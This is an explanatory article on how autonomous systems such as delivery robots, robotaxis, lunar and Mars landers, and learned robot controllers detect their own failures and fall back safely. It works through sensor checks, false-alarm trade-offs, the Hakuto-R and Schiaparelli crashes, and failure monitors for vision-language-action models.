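# Can autonomous systems recognise their own failures and degrade gracefully in unanticipated situations?

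## What counts as recognising a failure and degrading gracefully?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless taxi, a spacecraft between contacts with Earth, or a software agent that books travel. Engineers design these systems around the problems they expect, but no one can anticipate every problem. When an unexpected one occurs, the system has to detect that its work is going badly and then degrade gracefully, which means losing some function while keeping the functions that safety depends on. Much of this vocabulary comes from fault-tolerant computing and is older than today's machine learning.

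A small, hypothetical delivery robot is carrying groceries along a riverside path. After a night of rain, water stands twenty centimetres deep in a dip in the path. The robot's camera and laser scanner both work, but its software has only processed images of dry or damp paving. It labels the flat, dark water as paving and steers the robot into it.

The robot should then respond in four steps. First, it has to detect the problem. Its wheels are turning at walking pace, but the camera images show it advancing at half that speed, and a monitor (the part of a system, or a separate system, that checks whether the rest is working properly) compares the two figures and flags the mismatch. Second, it has to diagnose the cause, because a worn motor, a snagged carrier bag and deep water all slow a robot down but call for different responses. Third, it chooses a fallback, meaning whatever it does in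 place of its normal task. If a motor is failing, it should stop and wait. In water, waiting may flood the battery, so backing out the way it came is the better choice. Fourth, it reports its position, a picture and a best guess at the cause, so that somebody can recover the groceries and route the next robot elsewhere.

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. A robot that detects a problem but cannot diagnose it may park in the water. One that backs out without alerting anyone leaves the robots behind it free to take the same path. Something close to the invented case happened in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A delivery robot battles the elements in West Hollywood* (2026). A Coco Robotics machine struggled at the kerb of a flooded street, then backed up and reached the pavement. The manoeuvre would look the same whether onboard software or a remote employee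 chose to reverse. The article does not establish which did, and the company did not reply to the newspaper before publication.

Umeå University's *Autonomous Systems' Ability to Understand Their Own Limitations*, the outline of a research project, covers the beginning and end of this sequence. It says a system must be able to realise that its plan will not work, or that it is "confused", and then tell a human, giving the likely reasons. Words like "confused" are shorthand. In the functional sense, a system recognises a failure when it produces a signal that tends to rise when the work is going wrong and stay low when it is going right, and that can change what happens next. A smoke alarm recognises smoke in this sense. Having this ability does not show whether a system is conscious. The engineering body SAE International separates the two ideas in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms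 Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It defines monitoring as the sensing and processing of data by a human or a machine, and expects the more automated vehicles to monitor their own performance. It reserves the term "receptivity", which it describes as an aspect of consciousness, for people.

### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, though everyday speech mixes them up. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the usual definitions. A failure is the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

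In the robot, the fault is an image classifier with no category for standing water, which lay dormant through a dry summer. The error is a square on the robot's internal map labelled "paving" where there is a pond. The failure occurs when the wheels enter the water and the delivery stalls. Many errors never cause a failure (the robot might have turned onto another path before reaching the pond), and a monitor is most useful between the error and the failure. Comparing wheel speed with progress detects the problem only once the robot is in the water. A check on the map could detect it sooner, since still water tends to reflect a laser beam away from the scanner, leaving a suspicious gap in the data.

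Designers anticipate some faults and write rules for them. If a camera dies, for example, its images stop arriving, a timer runs out, and the software follows the rule for dead cameras. An unanticipated situation is one that neither the designers' rules nor the training data covered, and it can arise even when every component is working. Burton and McDermid (2023) explain in *Closing the gaps* that car-safety standards divide along roughly this line. ISO 26262 addresses risks from component faults, while ISO 21448 addresses hazards from a function that was never good enough for the situation, for example because of the limits of a sensor or a learned component. ISO 21448 calls whatever exposes the weakness a "triggering condition", and it distinguishes known triggering conditions from unknown ones.

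Whether a situation is unanticipated depends on what the designers knew at the time. Deep water is now an anticipated hazard, at least for robotaxis. After a Waymo robotaxi stopped in floodwater in Atlanta in May 2026, the Georgia Tech researcher Glen Chou told WSB-TV, in *Here’s why a Waymo stopped driving when it hit floodwaters* (2026), that such cars typically struggle to estimate the depth of a puddle. Once engineers know this, the next flood is no longer unanticipated, though the cars may well still be unable to handle it.

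Failure is harder to define when the written specification is at fault. Avižienis and colleagues point out that a service can comply with its specification and still be a failure, because the specification did not describe what the system was for, and that people may recognise this only afterwards, from the consequences. Suppose the robot's specification requires it to keep to the paving, stay below walking pace and stop for any object taller than five centimetres. The robot could meet all three requirements, as far as its software can determine, and still drive into the pond, without a compliance monitor detecting a failure.

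Burton and McDermid use the term "ontological uncertainty" for a model's complete ignorance of something relevant, and they hold that resolving it requires measures external to the system. That seems right for diagnosis but may be slightly too strong for detection. The robot detects the flood without any concept of water, because comparing wheel speed with progress reveals a symptom without identifying the cause. Still, somebody had to decide to measure progress, and the comparison will miss any surprise that leaves progress unchanged. Burton and McDermid also distinguish robustness, the ability to cope with foreseen events, from resilience, the ability to absorb unforeseen ones. In their view, ISO 21448 does not address resilience to unknown triggering conditions or offer guidance on setting a numerical limit for how many may remain.

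### Ways of failing safely

In ordinary engineering usage, a fail-safe system enters a harmless state when something breaks. Many gas hobs, for example, have a valve that shuts off the gas when the flame goes out. A fail-operational system keeps doing its full job despite the fault, as a laptop does when it loses mains power and switches to its battery. Graceful degradation lies between these, with the system still working but less well. When a car's power steering loses its assistance, the wheel becomes heavy, but the driver can still steer.

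*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) reports that publications on automated driving widely use terms such as fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational without defining them, and that existing definitions are partly ambiguous. Avižienis and colleagues define a fail-safe system by the consequences of its failures, which must all be minor "to an acceptable extent", so someone still has to decide what is acceptable. A manufacturer's claim that a vehicle is fail-operational therefore means little unless we know which faults it covers, which functions survive them and for how long.

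Being fail-safe is enough only if a system can reach a harmless state when it fails. A gas hob always can, but an airliner at cruising height cannot, which is why it needs so many backup components. Road vehicles fall in between. Their usual fallback is a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state, and the remaining risk depends on where the vehicle stops. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that during the San Francisco floods of November 2026, a Waymo stopped in front of water spouting from a manhole and blocked one of the only passable lanes.

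Designers write degraded modes in advance, so even in an unanticipated situation, the system's response is one they planned. SAE International, for instance, allows for a "limp-home mode" that restricts a vehicle's speed or movement during a fallback. Designers hope that a few generic responses (slow down, back out, stop, call someone) will be enough for problems nobody thought of.

### Missed detections and false alarms

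A monitor can fail to flag a failure, called a missed detection, or flag one when nothing is wrong, called a false alarm. The two errors are linked because most monitors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the robot halts when its score, the share of wheel travel that does not become forward movement, exceeds a threshold. The score might be 2% on dry paving, up to 15% on wet leaves, and anywhere from 10% to 60% in standing water. With a 30% threshold, the robot never halts for leaves but misses the shallower floods. Lowering the threshold to 8% catches every flood but also makes the robot stop repeatedly for wet leaves. No threshold eliminates both errors, because the ranges overlap between 10% and 15%. Wherever scores overlap like this, lowering one error rate raises the other, and the only way to avoid the trade-off is to use a score that separates the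 ranges. The same is true of out-of-distribution detection, which scores how far an input differs from the data a system was trained on.

Waymo's cars made opposite errors at flooded roads within a single year. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Engadget, 2026) reports that the company recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles in May after one drove into a flooded road, then paused its San Francisco service in November after cars stopped at flooded streets and blocked intersections. These events are consistent with engineers having moved the threshold for stopping too far, but do not prove it.

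False alarms also swamp real ones when failures are rare, even with a monitor that sounds excellent. Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 fails, and that the monitor catches 95% of failing runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. Over 100,000 runs:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run fails | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Run goes well | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,094 | 98,906 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,094 alarms, 95 are real, which is about 9%. In symbols, with F for a failing run and A for an alarm:

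$$P(F \mid A) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} \approx 0.087$$

Catching more failures barely increases the share of alarms that are correct. Even if a monitor caught every failure, only about 9% of its alarms would be correct, because the 999 false alarms would remain. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to about 49%.

An alarm that is right 9% of the time can still be worth obeying. The monitor raises 999 false alarms for 95 real ones, or about ten and a half to one. If stopping does avert the failure, obeying every alarm is worthwhile whenever a failure is worse than about ten and a half needless stops. This is clearly true if the failure is running over a child, but much less obvious if the failure is wet groceries and the needless stop blocks a wheelchair ramp.

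The 9% figure applies only to ordinary days. When 1 run in 10 is going to fail, the same monitor with the same error rates is right in 91% of its alarms. Those error rates presumably came from tests on failures that somebody had already collected, so there is no reason to expect either the 95% detection rate or the 1% false-alarm rate to hold in a situation nobody foresaw.

### Where the system may work, and who is watching

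Designers can keep failures rare by restricting the conditions in which a system runs. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of conditions it is designed for, including roads, weather and speeds. SAE International gives the example of a vehicle that operates only within a particular military base, in daylight and at no more than 25 miles per hour.

A boundary of this kind helps only if the vehicle can tell when it has crossed it, so guidance from the University of York makes detecting that the conditions no longer hold a separate safety objective. The boundary can be blurry. For example, SAE International describes a motorway system that requires visible lane markings but can bridge a short faded stretch by following the car ahead or a digital map. If the markings stay hidden for longer, it asks the human to take over. The boundary can also be in the wrong place. If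 the delivery robot's domain is defined as "paved paths, daylight, no rain", the flooded dip falls inside it an hour after the rain has stopped.

SAE International lists "autonomous" among its deprecated terms, and the word covers very different amounts of human help. At one end, an operator steers and brakes the machine in real time, possibly from far away. Next, the system does part of the driving while an operator supervises and corrects it, for example by braking when adaptive cruise control is closing on the car ahead in a bend. In some vehicles, the person need not watch continuously but must be ready to take over on request. These categories describe a person's role rather than their conduct, so a driver who has stopped watching the road is still the driver under SAE International's definitions.

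Remote assistance is a more limited kind of help, in which a distant human advises a vehicle that still drives itself. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. AVSC (2023), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, describes vehicles requesting such guidance when they meet "triggers", circumstances that exceed what their designers built them to handle. This arrangement depends heavily on the vehicle detecting that it needs help. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, told AutoVision News, in *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, that frequent calls for help are not a safety problem in themselves, and that the danger is a vehicle that should have called and is instead "driving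 confused without realizing it". A supervisor in the driver's seat might notice this, but a remote assistant waiting for a call would not.

With no operator, the machine must do every step itself, and there may be nobody to read its report. Resuming also becomes harder. According to *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025), a vehicle can often resume by itself after a safety stop, but in some situations it still depends on outside support. Without that support, it stays where it stopped.

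## How does a machine check its own sensors?

A spacecraft landing on Mars cannot get help from an operator in time, because radio signals take minutes to reach Earth and the craft cannot pause its descent to wait. Its software therefore has to check whether its sensor measurements are sound. The usual methods are limit checks, timers, votes among several sensors, and comparisons between a measurement and a prediction. Engineers used all of them long before machine learning became common, and robots and vehicles with learned components still rely on them.

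### Limits, timers and votes

The simplest check compares a reading with fixed limits. If a thermometer on a garden wall reads 400 °C, it is broken. Limits can also apply to the sign of a value or to how fast it changes. After the European Space Agency (ESA) lost its Schiaparelli lander on Mars in 2016, the agency's Inspector General recommended several checks of this kind (Tolker-Nielsen, 2017, *EXOMARS 2016*). These included checks that altitude is not negative, that it does not go from 3.7 kilometres to a negative value within one second, and that a lander near the end of its descent does not accelerate faster than gravity would pull it.

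These checks take almost no computing, but they catch only values that are impossible or nearly so. An altimeter stuck at 5,000 metres passes all three, even when the aircraft is close to the ground. A check for readings that never change would catch the fault, but only if somebody had thought to include it.

A watchdog timer detects when software stops responding. It counts down to zero, and working software resets it at regular intervals, say ten times a second. If the software freezes, the counter reaches zero and a separate circuit restarts the computer, on a spacecraft often in a minimal "safe mode". Similar timers detect when sensors stop sending data, but a timer can't detect wrong numbers that arrive on time.

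Redundant sensors help software handle wrong readings. If two altimeters disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. With three, the software can vote, typically by taking the middle reading. If the altimeters read 4,990, 5,010 and 0 metres, it uses 4,990. A single faulty sensor can't push the middle value outside the range of the two good ones, however large its error. But extra hardware adds mass and expense. Schiaparelli had a single unit for measuring rotation and acceleration, and Tolker-Nielsen reports that a constant shortage of funds led the project to give up redundant electronics partway through development.

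### Comparing a measurement with a prediction

A machine with only one altimeter can still test it against a calculation. Landers carry an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. Starting from a known height and speed, the software adds up the accelerations to predict the altitude at any later moment. It then compares this prediction with the altimeter's reading:

$$d^2 = \frac{(z - \hat{z})^2}{S}, \qquad S = \sigma_{\text{pred}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{meas}}^2$$

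Here $z$ is the measured altitude, $\hat{z}$ is the predicted altitude, and $S$ is the variance engineers expect in the gap between them when everything works. If the errors in the prediction and the measurement are independent, $S$ is the sum of their variances. Squaring the gap makes high and low readings count alike. Dividing by $S$ scales the squared gap to the expected variance, because a gap of 400 metres is much more significant when the prediction is precise than when it is vague. The software rejects the reading if the result, $d^2$, exceeds a threshold. A threshold of 9 corresponds to a gap of three standard deviations.

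Suppose the software predicts an altitude of 5,000 metres, with a standard deviation of 200 metres. For the altimeter, 100 metres is a realistic figure. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, assumed that value for Schiaparelli's radar ranges when they reconstructed its descent. Then

$$S = 200^2 + 100^2 = 50{,}000 \text{ m}^2$$

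and the gap has an expected standard deviation of about 224 metres. A reading of 5,400 metres gives $d^2 = 400^2 / 50{,}000 = 3.2$, so the software accepts it. A reading of 8,000 metres gives $d^2 = 3{,}000^2 / 50{,}000 = 180$, twenty times the threshold, so the software rejects it. Any gap above about 670 metres fails the test.

If the errors follow a bell curve, a healthy altimeter's error still exceeds the threshold in about 1 reading in 370. At ten readings a second, that produces a false alarm about every 37 seconds, so designers often require several failed checks in a row before the software acts.

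The formula gives the same result if we swap the measurement and the prediction. A large $d^2$ therefore shows that the two disagree, but it doesn't show which is wrong, or whether both are fine and someone set $S$ too small. The software needs another rule to decide what to distrust, and engineers have to write it before the flight.

### Faults that two sensors share

Adding a second channel looks like excellent value on paper. If each of two independent channels misses 1 fault in 100, both miss the same fault only 1 time in 10,000. But suppose that in 1 case in 200 a shared cause blinds both, such as dust on both lenses or a bug in the code that both run. With $c$ for the probability of the shared cause and $p$ for each channel's own miss rate:

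$$P(\text{both miss}) = c + (1 - c)\,p^2 = 0.005 + 0.995 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0051$$

Out of 10,000 faults, the pair now misses about 51 instead of 1. Making each channel ten times better removes only the one miss that was due to chance and leaves the other 50. Adding a third channel with the same weakness helps no more than that. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and no number of similar sensors can bring the miss rate below the probability of the shared cause.

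The Japanese company ispace had this problem in June 2025, when its second lunar lander crashed. The lander had two laser rangefinders to measure its distance to the ground. According to ispace (2025), valid readings arrived too late for the lander to slow down enough before it reached the surface. The company ruled out the guidance software and the propulsion system, and concluded that the rangefinders' performance had probably deteriorated in flight or had never been as good as expected.

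Mynavi News' *ispaceには何が足りなかったのか?* (2026), an account of the external review that followed, explains why the second rangefinder did not help. The software allowed for one of the two to fail. Engineers had recognised that both might underperform together, and the American firm Draper, which handled guidance, had reported this to ispace as a remaining risk, but nobody had built in a fallback. The team had also treated the rangefinder as a black box, modelling it from its specification sheet, and had never tested it at real descent speed. Any gap between the specification and the device would have affected both units.

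The reviewers recommended adding terrain-relative navigation, in which a lander works out its position from camera images of the ground. A camera can fail too, but it is less likely to fail for the same reason as a laser.

### Hakuto-R Mission 1

ispace had lost its first lander two years earlier, and on that occasion the rangefinder worked. ispace's *Landing Anomaly Identified for Future Mission Improvements* (2023) sets out what happened. The Hakuto-R Mission 1 lander began its descent at 00:40 on 26 April 2023, Japan time, from about 100 kilometres above the Moon. Its software estimated altitude by combining inertial measurements with the laser readings. At a briefing covered by SpaceNews, ispace executives said that the two had converged as the descent went on.

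The lander then crossed the rim of Atlas, the crater where it was to land. The ground below dropped about 3 kilometres, so the measured altitude jumped by the same amount. A software filter compared the reading with the estimated altitude and found a larger gap than its designers had allowed for. It classified the rangefinder as faulty, and the software blocked the sensor's data from then on.

The engine went on slowing the lander as planned. By the scheduled landing time, about 1:43, the lander was upright and descending at less than 1 metre per second. It estimated its altitude as zero, but it was still about 5 kilometres up. At that speed it would have needed well over an hour to reach the ground, and it ran out of fuel first. It then fell freely and, according to SpaceNews, hit the surface at more than 100 metres per second.

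The cliff accounts for about 3 of the 5 kilometres. ispace does not say in its statement what caused the rest. Drift is a plausible contributor, because inertial estimates accumulate error when no outside measurement corrects them.

ispace had included the filter on purpose. Its chief technology officer, Ryo Ujiie, said the aim was "to make our control system more robust against a sensor hardware failure". At the landing site that the company originally chose, this was a sensible precaution. Lacus Somniorum is a plain with few craters, and a sudden jump of 3 kilometres there would almost certainly have meant a broken rangefinder. ispace changed the site after the mission's critical design review in February 2021, in order, Ujiie said, to "maximize the benefit of the mission" for itself and its customers. The space writer Mehta, in *Moon Monday #129*, reports that the company settled on the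 Atlas target only a month before the launch in December 2022, and that its extensive tests had been for the earlier site.

ispace did run many landing simulations before the attempt, but it concedes that they did not adequately include the terrain along the new route. Mynavi News reports that wider simulations would have exposed the flaw. Draper had written the software, yet Ujiie accepted the blame on ispace's behalf, because the requirements had come from ispace.

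The worked example, whose numbers are illustrative and not ispace's, shows why a looser test would have been a poor remedy. In it, a 3-kilometre jump scored 180 against a threshold of 9. If the engineers had allowed for unknown terrain by adding a standard deviation of 1,500 metres to the prediction, $S$ would have grown to 2,300,000 m² and the jump would have scored 3.9, so the software would have accepted it. But the software would also have accepted a rangefinder that was wrong by 4,500 metres, which is useless close to the ground. A map of the crater would have been better, because the software could have predicted the drop and kept the test strict.

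Later readings could also have helped. After the rim, a healthy rangefinder's readings should differ from the inertial estimate by a steady amount, which would not be true of many broken sensors. Continuing to compare the two might therefore have justified readmitting the rangefinder. However, a sensor with a constant error would produce the same pattern, and distinguishing that error from a cliff would require a third source of information.

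### Schiaparelli

ESA's Schiaparelli lander crashed on Mars on 19 October 2016 after accepting an altitude below ground level. Tolker-Nielsen traces the error to the parachute's opening, when the lander swung hard and rotated faster than its inertial unit could measure. Aboudan and colleagues put that limit at about 187.5 degrees per second.

When the unit reached its limit, it raised a "saturation" flag. While the flag was up, the software treated the lander as turning steadily at the maximum rate, when it was actually swinging back and forth. The engineers expected the flag to last 15 milliseconds, long enough to add an error of about 3 degrees. According to Aboudan and colleagues, the saturation lasted a full second. By then, the lander's estimated orientation was wrong by about 165 degrees, nearly upside down. The swinging soon died away, and the lander descended normally under its parachute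 with the error still in memory.

The software then dropped the heat shield and switched on the radar, which returned good readings. Radar measures distance along its beam, so the software has to convert this to a height using the lander's tilt. For a single beam, the height is

$$h = r \cos\theta$$

where $r$ is the measured distance and $\theta$ the beam's angle from straight down. A beam pointing straight down over 4,000 metres gives 4,000 metres. With $\theta$ wrongly set at 165 degrees, the same reading gives about −3,900 metres.

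Nothing on board checked whether the altitude was plausible. The software did compare the radar with the inertial unit, and it correctly detected a continuous disagreement for more than five seconds. But the designers had assumed that any such disagreement would come from the radar, and had reasoned that landing was impossible without the radar. After the time limit, the software therefore used the radar's readings anyway and combined them with the faulty orientation.

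The software then behaved correctly for a lander at or below ground level. It released the parachute and fired the thrusters. It was programmed to switch them off once the lander's estimated energy, calculated from its height and speed, fell below a set value, and the large negative height estimate met that condition immediately. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed* reports that the thrusters burned for 3 seconds instead of the planned 30. The lander also activated the systems meant for use on the ground while it was still about 3.7 kilometres up. It fell for 34 seconds and struck Mars at roughly 150 metres per second.

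A check on the sign of the altitude would have flagged the problem. So would a check against the radar, which was receiving echoes from the ground even though an upside-down lander would have pointed it at the sky. The inquiry board believed that the lander could potentially still have landed, for instance by using the radar to recalculate its tilt. That would have required backup modes that nobody had written.

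### Where the expectations come from

In both crashes the rangefinder was working, but the software was designed to treat it as faulty when its readings seemed implausible. ispace's software then discarded the readings, while ESA's kept using them. Neither fallback worked, because the error was in the software's assumptions about the terrain (ispace) or the lander's orientation (ESA). A plausibility check depends on its designers' expectations, so it can fail when those expectations are wrong.

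Adding more checks does not always solve this. Tolker-Nielsen's recommended list would probably have caught Schiaparelli's error, but it would have done little for Hakuto-R. That lander's estimated altitude reached zero on schedule, so neither the list's check for negative altitude nor its comparison with the planned timeline would have flagged an error by then. A limit on sudden changes in altitude might have made matters worse, because the reading that jumped was correct. Limits based on physics seem safer than limits based on a mission plan, because moving the landing site does not change gravity. However, there are few such physical limits, and they do not catch most wrong readings.

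Tests can miss a bad assumption if they share it. ESA's team used Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied inputs. Their parachute model left out the pulsing of the canopy that occurs at supersonic speed, and so predicted much gentler swinging than the lander experienced. Even so, one simulated case exceeded 150 degrees per second, and the inquiry found the margin between that rate and the sensor's limit clearly inadequate. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory ran its own, more detailed model after the crash, a considerable number of cases exceeded the limit. ESA's team had never treated saturation as a risk, so they neither tested how the unit behaved when saturated nor designed the software to handle it. This was a common-cause failure in the design process, because the same mistaken belief undermined both the check and the test of the check. Tolker-Nielsen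 recommended adding worst-case analysis, which starts from the most damaging combination of conditions and works out what the lander would do.

ispace has made a similar change. Mynavi News reports that the company used to derive its fault handling from an analysis of hardware failures. A crater rim is not a hardware failure, and an analysis that starts from broken parts has no obvious place for one. The company is adding a second analysis that starts from abnormal scenarios in the critical phases of a mission and includes fallback plans. Its record so far shows how specific a repair can be. Company officials said that the software fixes made after the first crash worked on the second mission, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Hardware Failure Doomed ispace’s Mission 2* (2025), and that lander crashed because of its rangefinder instead. The next attempt is some way off. sorae's *ispace、月着陸船「ULTRA」の基本設計審査を完了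 エンジン変更を反映し次の開発段階へ* (2026) reports that ispace's new lander, ULTRA, passed its preliminary design review in November 2026 and is due to launch in 2028.

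## How can a learned controller tell that it is about to fail?

Engineers can check a lander's altimeter because they know what an altitude is and can write rules about it. They can't write similar rules for a robot arm that learned to stack plates by imitating recorded demonstrations. Its controller is a neural network that turns camera images into movements through millions or billions of numerical weights, and none of its code refers to plates. A monitor for such a controller has to look for signs of trouble in the network's internal numbers, the movements it plans, or the video of what happens.

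Most recent experiments use vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA receives camera images, the robot's current position and a written instruction such as "close the drawer". It plans a short series of movements, carries out the first few, then takes new images and plans again. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that these models succeed in as many as 80–90% of attempts at tasks they were trained on, but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

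### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Training adjusts a network's weights until its outputs fit the training examples, but it barely constrains the outputs for very different inputs. The network still computes an output for those inputs, because its arithmetic works on any image. A controller trained only on dry plates will plan a grasp for a wet one, and nothing in the plan will mark the plate as unusual.

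Classifiers at least attach a probability to each output, but this probability can rise as the input becomes stranger. Take the delivery robot that drove into the flooded dip. Suppose its classifier has only two labels, paving and grass, and condenses the evidence into a score $z$ that is higher for smooth, grey surfaces. It converts the score into a probability:

$$P(\text{paving}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

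Damp paving might score 4, which gives a 98.2% probability of paving. Floodwater is smoother and greyer than any paving in the training images, so it might score 8, which gives 99.97%. The formula compares paving with grass but doesn't measure how far the image is from both.

Gu and colleagues found that a VLA's own probabilities were just as unhelpful on a real robot. The model, π0-FAST, writes its planned movements as a string of symbols and assigns a probability to each. The researchers used these probabilities to calculate four warning scores, all borrowed from work on language models, where such scores also do poorly. They judged each score by its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run scores higher than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation of failed and successful runs gives 100%. The four scores reached 51–59% on familiar tasks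 and 46–54% on new ones.

### Four kinds of monitor

The first kind measures how far an input is from the training data. It does this with the network's features, the list of numbers that an internal layer computes from the input. Engineers record the features for the training data and calculate their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each feature varies and which ones vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input with features $f$ is then

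$$d^2 = (f - \mu)^\top \, \Sigma^{-1} \, (f - \mu)$$

With a single feature, $d^2$ is the same as the altimeter test, a squared gap divided by a variance. With several features, it also detects unusual combinations. Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally far from the mean in straight-line distance, but the first has a $d^2$ of about 4 and the second has a $d^2$ of 80, because it combines a high value of one feature with a low value of the other, which is rare for this pair.

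*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) adapts this formula to VLAs. It calculates a separate distance for each movement in the plan and uses the largest. Many VLAs build every plan from fresh random noise, which changes the features even when the scene stays the same, so the method reuses one fixed noise sample. It needs no examples of failure, which are costly and sometimes dangerous to collect.

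A second kind of monitor checks whether the controller's plans agree with each other. It can have the controller generate many plans from the same image and measure how much they vary, or compare plans made at different times. If a robot plans ten movements, carries out five and then plans ten more, the two plans overlap for five movements, and large differences in that overlap suggest erratic control.

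Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes a monitor called Sentinel that includes such a check, STAC. STAC draws many plans at each step and compares the overlapping parts of the two sets. This takes time. Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026), in *ReAP*, measured 67 milliseconds for a VLA to plan once and 224 milliseconds with STAC running, using 32 plans per step. Seligmann and colleagues compare just one plan with the next, which costs almost nothing. Because good controllers also change their plans occasionally, they smooth the result heavily:

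$$s_t = 0.9\, s_{t-1} + 0.1\, \hat{s}_t$$

Here $\hat{s}_t$ is the newest disagreement and $s_t$ is the smoothed score. Smoothing delays the warning: after a lasting jump in disagreement, the score takes about seven planning steps to rise halfway to its new level.

Measuring disagreement also fails to detect robots that are consistently wrong. In one of Gu and colleagues' simulated examples, the arm misses the object and carries on to the placing movement with an empty gripper.

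The third kind of monitor is a classifier that learns to predict failure from past runs. To build one, called SAFE, Gu and colleagues ran VLAs many times, recorded only whether each run succeeded, and trained a small network to predict the outcome from the VLA's internal features. SAFE trains in under a minute and adds less than a millisecond per step. One version sums its outputs over the run, so persistent signs of failure raise the score more than a brief anomaly does.

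Labelling every moment of a failed run "failed" trains the classifier to treat the early moments as bad, even though the run may have gone well until its last second. Liu and colleagues instead use labels that rise steadily from 0 at the start of a failed run to 1 at the end. They trained SAFE with each kind of label on simulated runs of OpenVLA, another VLA. With rising labels, the average first alarm came 64% of the way through a failed run instead of 93%, counting a missed failure as 100%. But balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm, fell from 0.80 to 0.69.

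Liu and colleagues' own monitor, ReAP, has two parts and raises an alarm if either part detects a problem. The first classifies the current camera images. The second takes the planned movements, predicts the image features a few steps later, and scores this prediction, so it can flag a bad plan before the robot carries it out. When the researchers retrained the second part without the planned movements, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60, which suggests that it does use the plan.

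The fourth kind uses a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to judge from the video whether the task is progressing. Sentinel combines one with STAC, which detects erratic movement, so that it can also detect when a robot moves smoothly without making progress. Agia tested Sentinel in simulation on pushing a T-shaped block, closing a box and covering an object, and on a real robot that tucked in a chair. Sentinel needs no failure data, like Seligmann and colleagues' method.

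Vision-language models tend to be slow. Liu and colleagues tried RoboMeter, a relatively fast model that estimates progress from eight video frames. It took 109 milliseconds per estimate, compared with 10 milliseconds for ReAP's image classifier, and the two had almost the same balanced accuracy. RoboMeter gave some failed runs high progress scores, perhaps because a plate about to slide off a stack looks much like one safely on it.

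### Setting the threshold

Conformal calibration sets a monitor's threshold from successful runs that the monitor did not train on. Engineers take the highest score from each run, because a single crossing is enough to raise an alarm, and sort these scores from smallest to largest. With $n$ runs and a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

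and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 successful runs and a 5% target, $k = 100 \times 0.95 = 95$, so the threshold is the 95th smallest score.

This works because a new successful run from the same conditions as the other 99 is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Its score exceeds the threshold only if it lands in places 96 to 100, which has a probability of 5%. The scores do not need to follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution.

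The 5% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that engineers might have collected. For any one set, the true false-alarm rate will differ from it by a couple of percentage points. With fewer than 19 runs, the formula requires a score beyond the largest one, so no threshold can guarantee 5%.

The guarantee limits false alarms on similar runs but doesn't cover how many failures the monitor will catch. A monitor that produced random numbers would still meet the 5% target, flagging 5% of good runs and 5% of failing ones. Researchers therefore have to measure the detection rate on real failures, and impossibility theorems limit what anyone can guarantee about detecting unforeseen ones.

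A fixed threshold can be a poor fit if the score normally changes during a run, for example because grasping a cup looks riskier than moving through empty air. Gu and colleagues therefore let the threshold vary over time:

$$\delta_t = \mu_t + q\, m_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at moment $t$, $m_t$ is their typical spread, and calibration sets $q$ so that whole runs stay below the line. If each moment had a separate 5% threshold instead, 64% of good runs would cross the line at least once in 20 independent moments. Seligmann and colleagues keep a constant threshold because some of their runs last much longer than others, so the moments are hard to line up.

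Combining monitors also weakens the guarantee. If two monitors each have a 5% false-alarm rate and either can raise the alarm, up to 10% of good runs will trigger it.

### New tasks and changed rooms

Failure detectors' performance drops most when the task is new. Gu and colleagues ran π0-FAST on a Franka arm, a common research robot, and collected 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each of 13 tasks, from pressing a button to unfolding a cloth. They trained SAFE on ten of the tasks and held out three, and repeated this with five different splits. SAFE's ROC-AUC was 87% on familiar tasks and 64% on the held-out ones, so on a new task it would score a failed run above a successful one about two times in three. The best distance measure reached 80% on familiar tasks and 60% on held-out ones.

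In simulation, SAFE dropped much less, from 81% to 78% on average. This may be because the controllers fail differently there. When π0-FAST fails in simulation, the arm often drifts into a strange position outside the camera's view, whatever the task, and the controller's features end up in the same region. On the real robot, the researchers found no clear separation between the features of failed and successful runs, and suggest that the failures were too varied.

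The threshold is also less reliable on new tasks. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, its false alarms exceeded the target on three of five benchmarks. The guarantee no longer applied because the new runs came from different conditions than the calibration runs.

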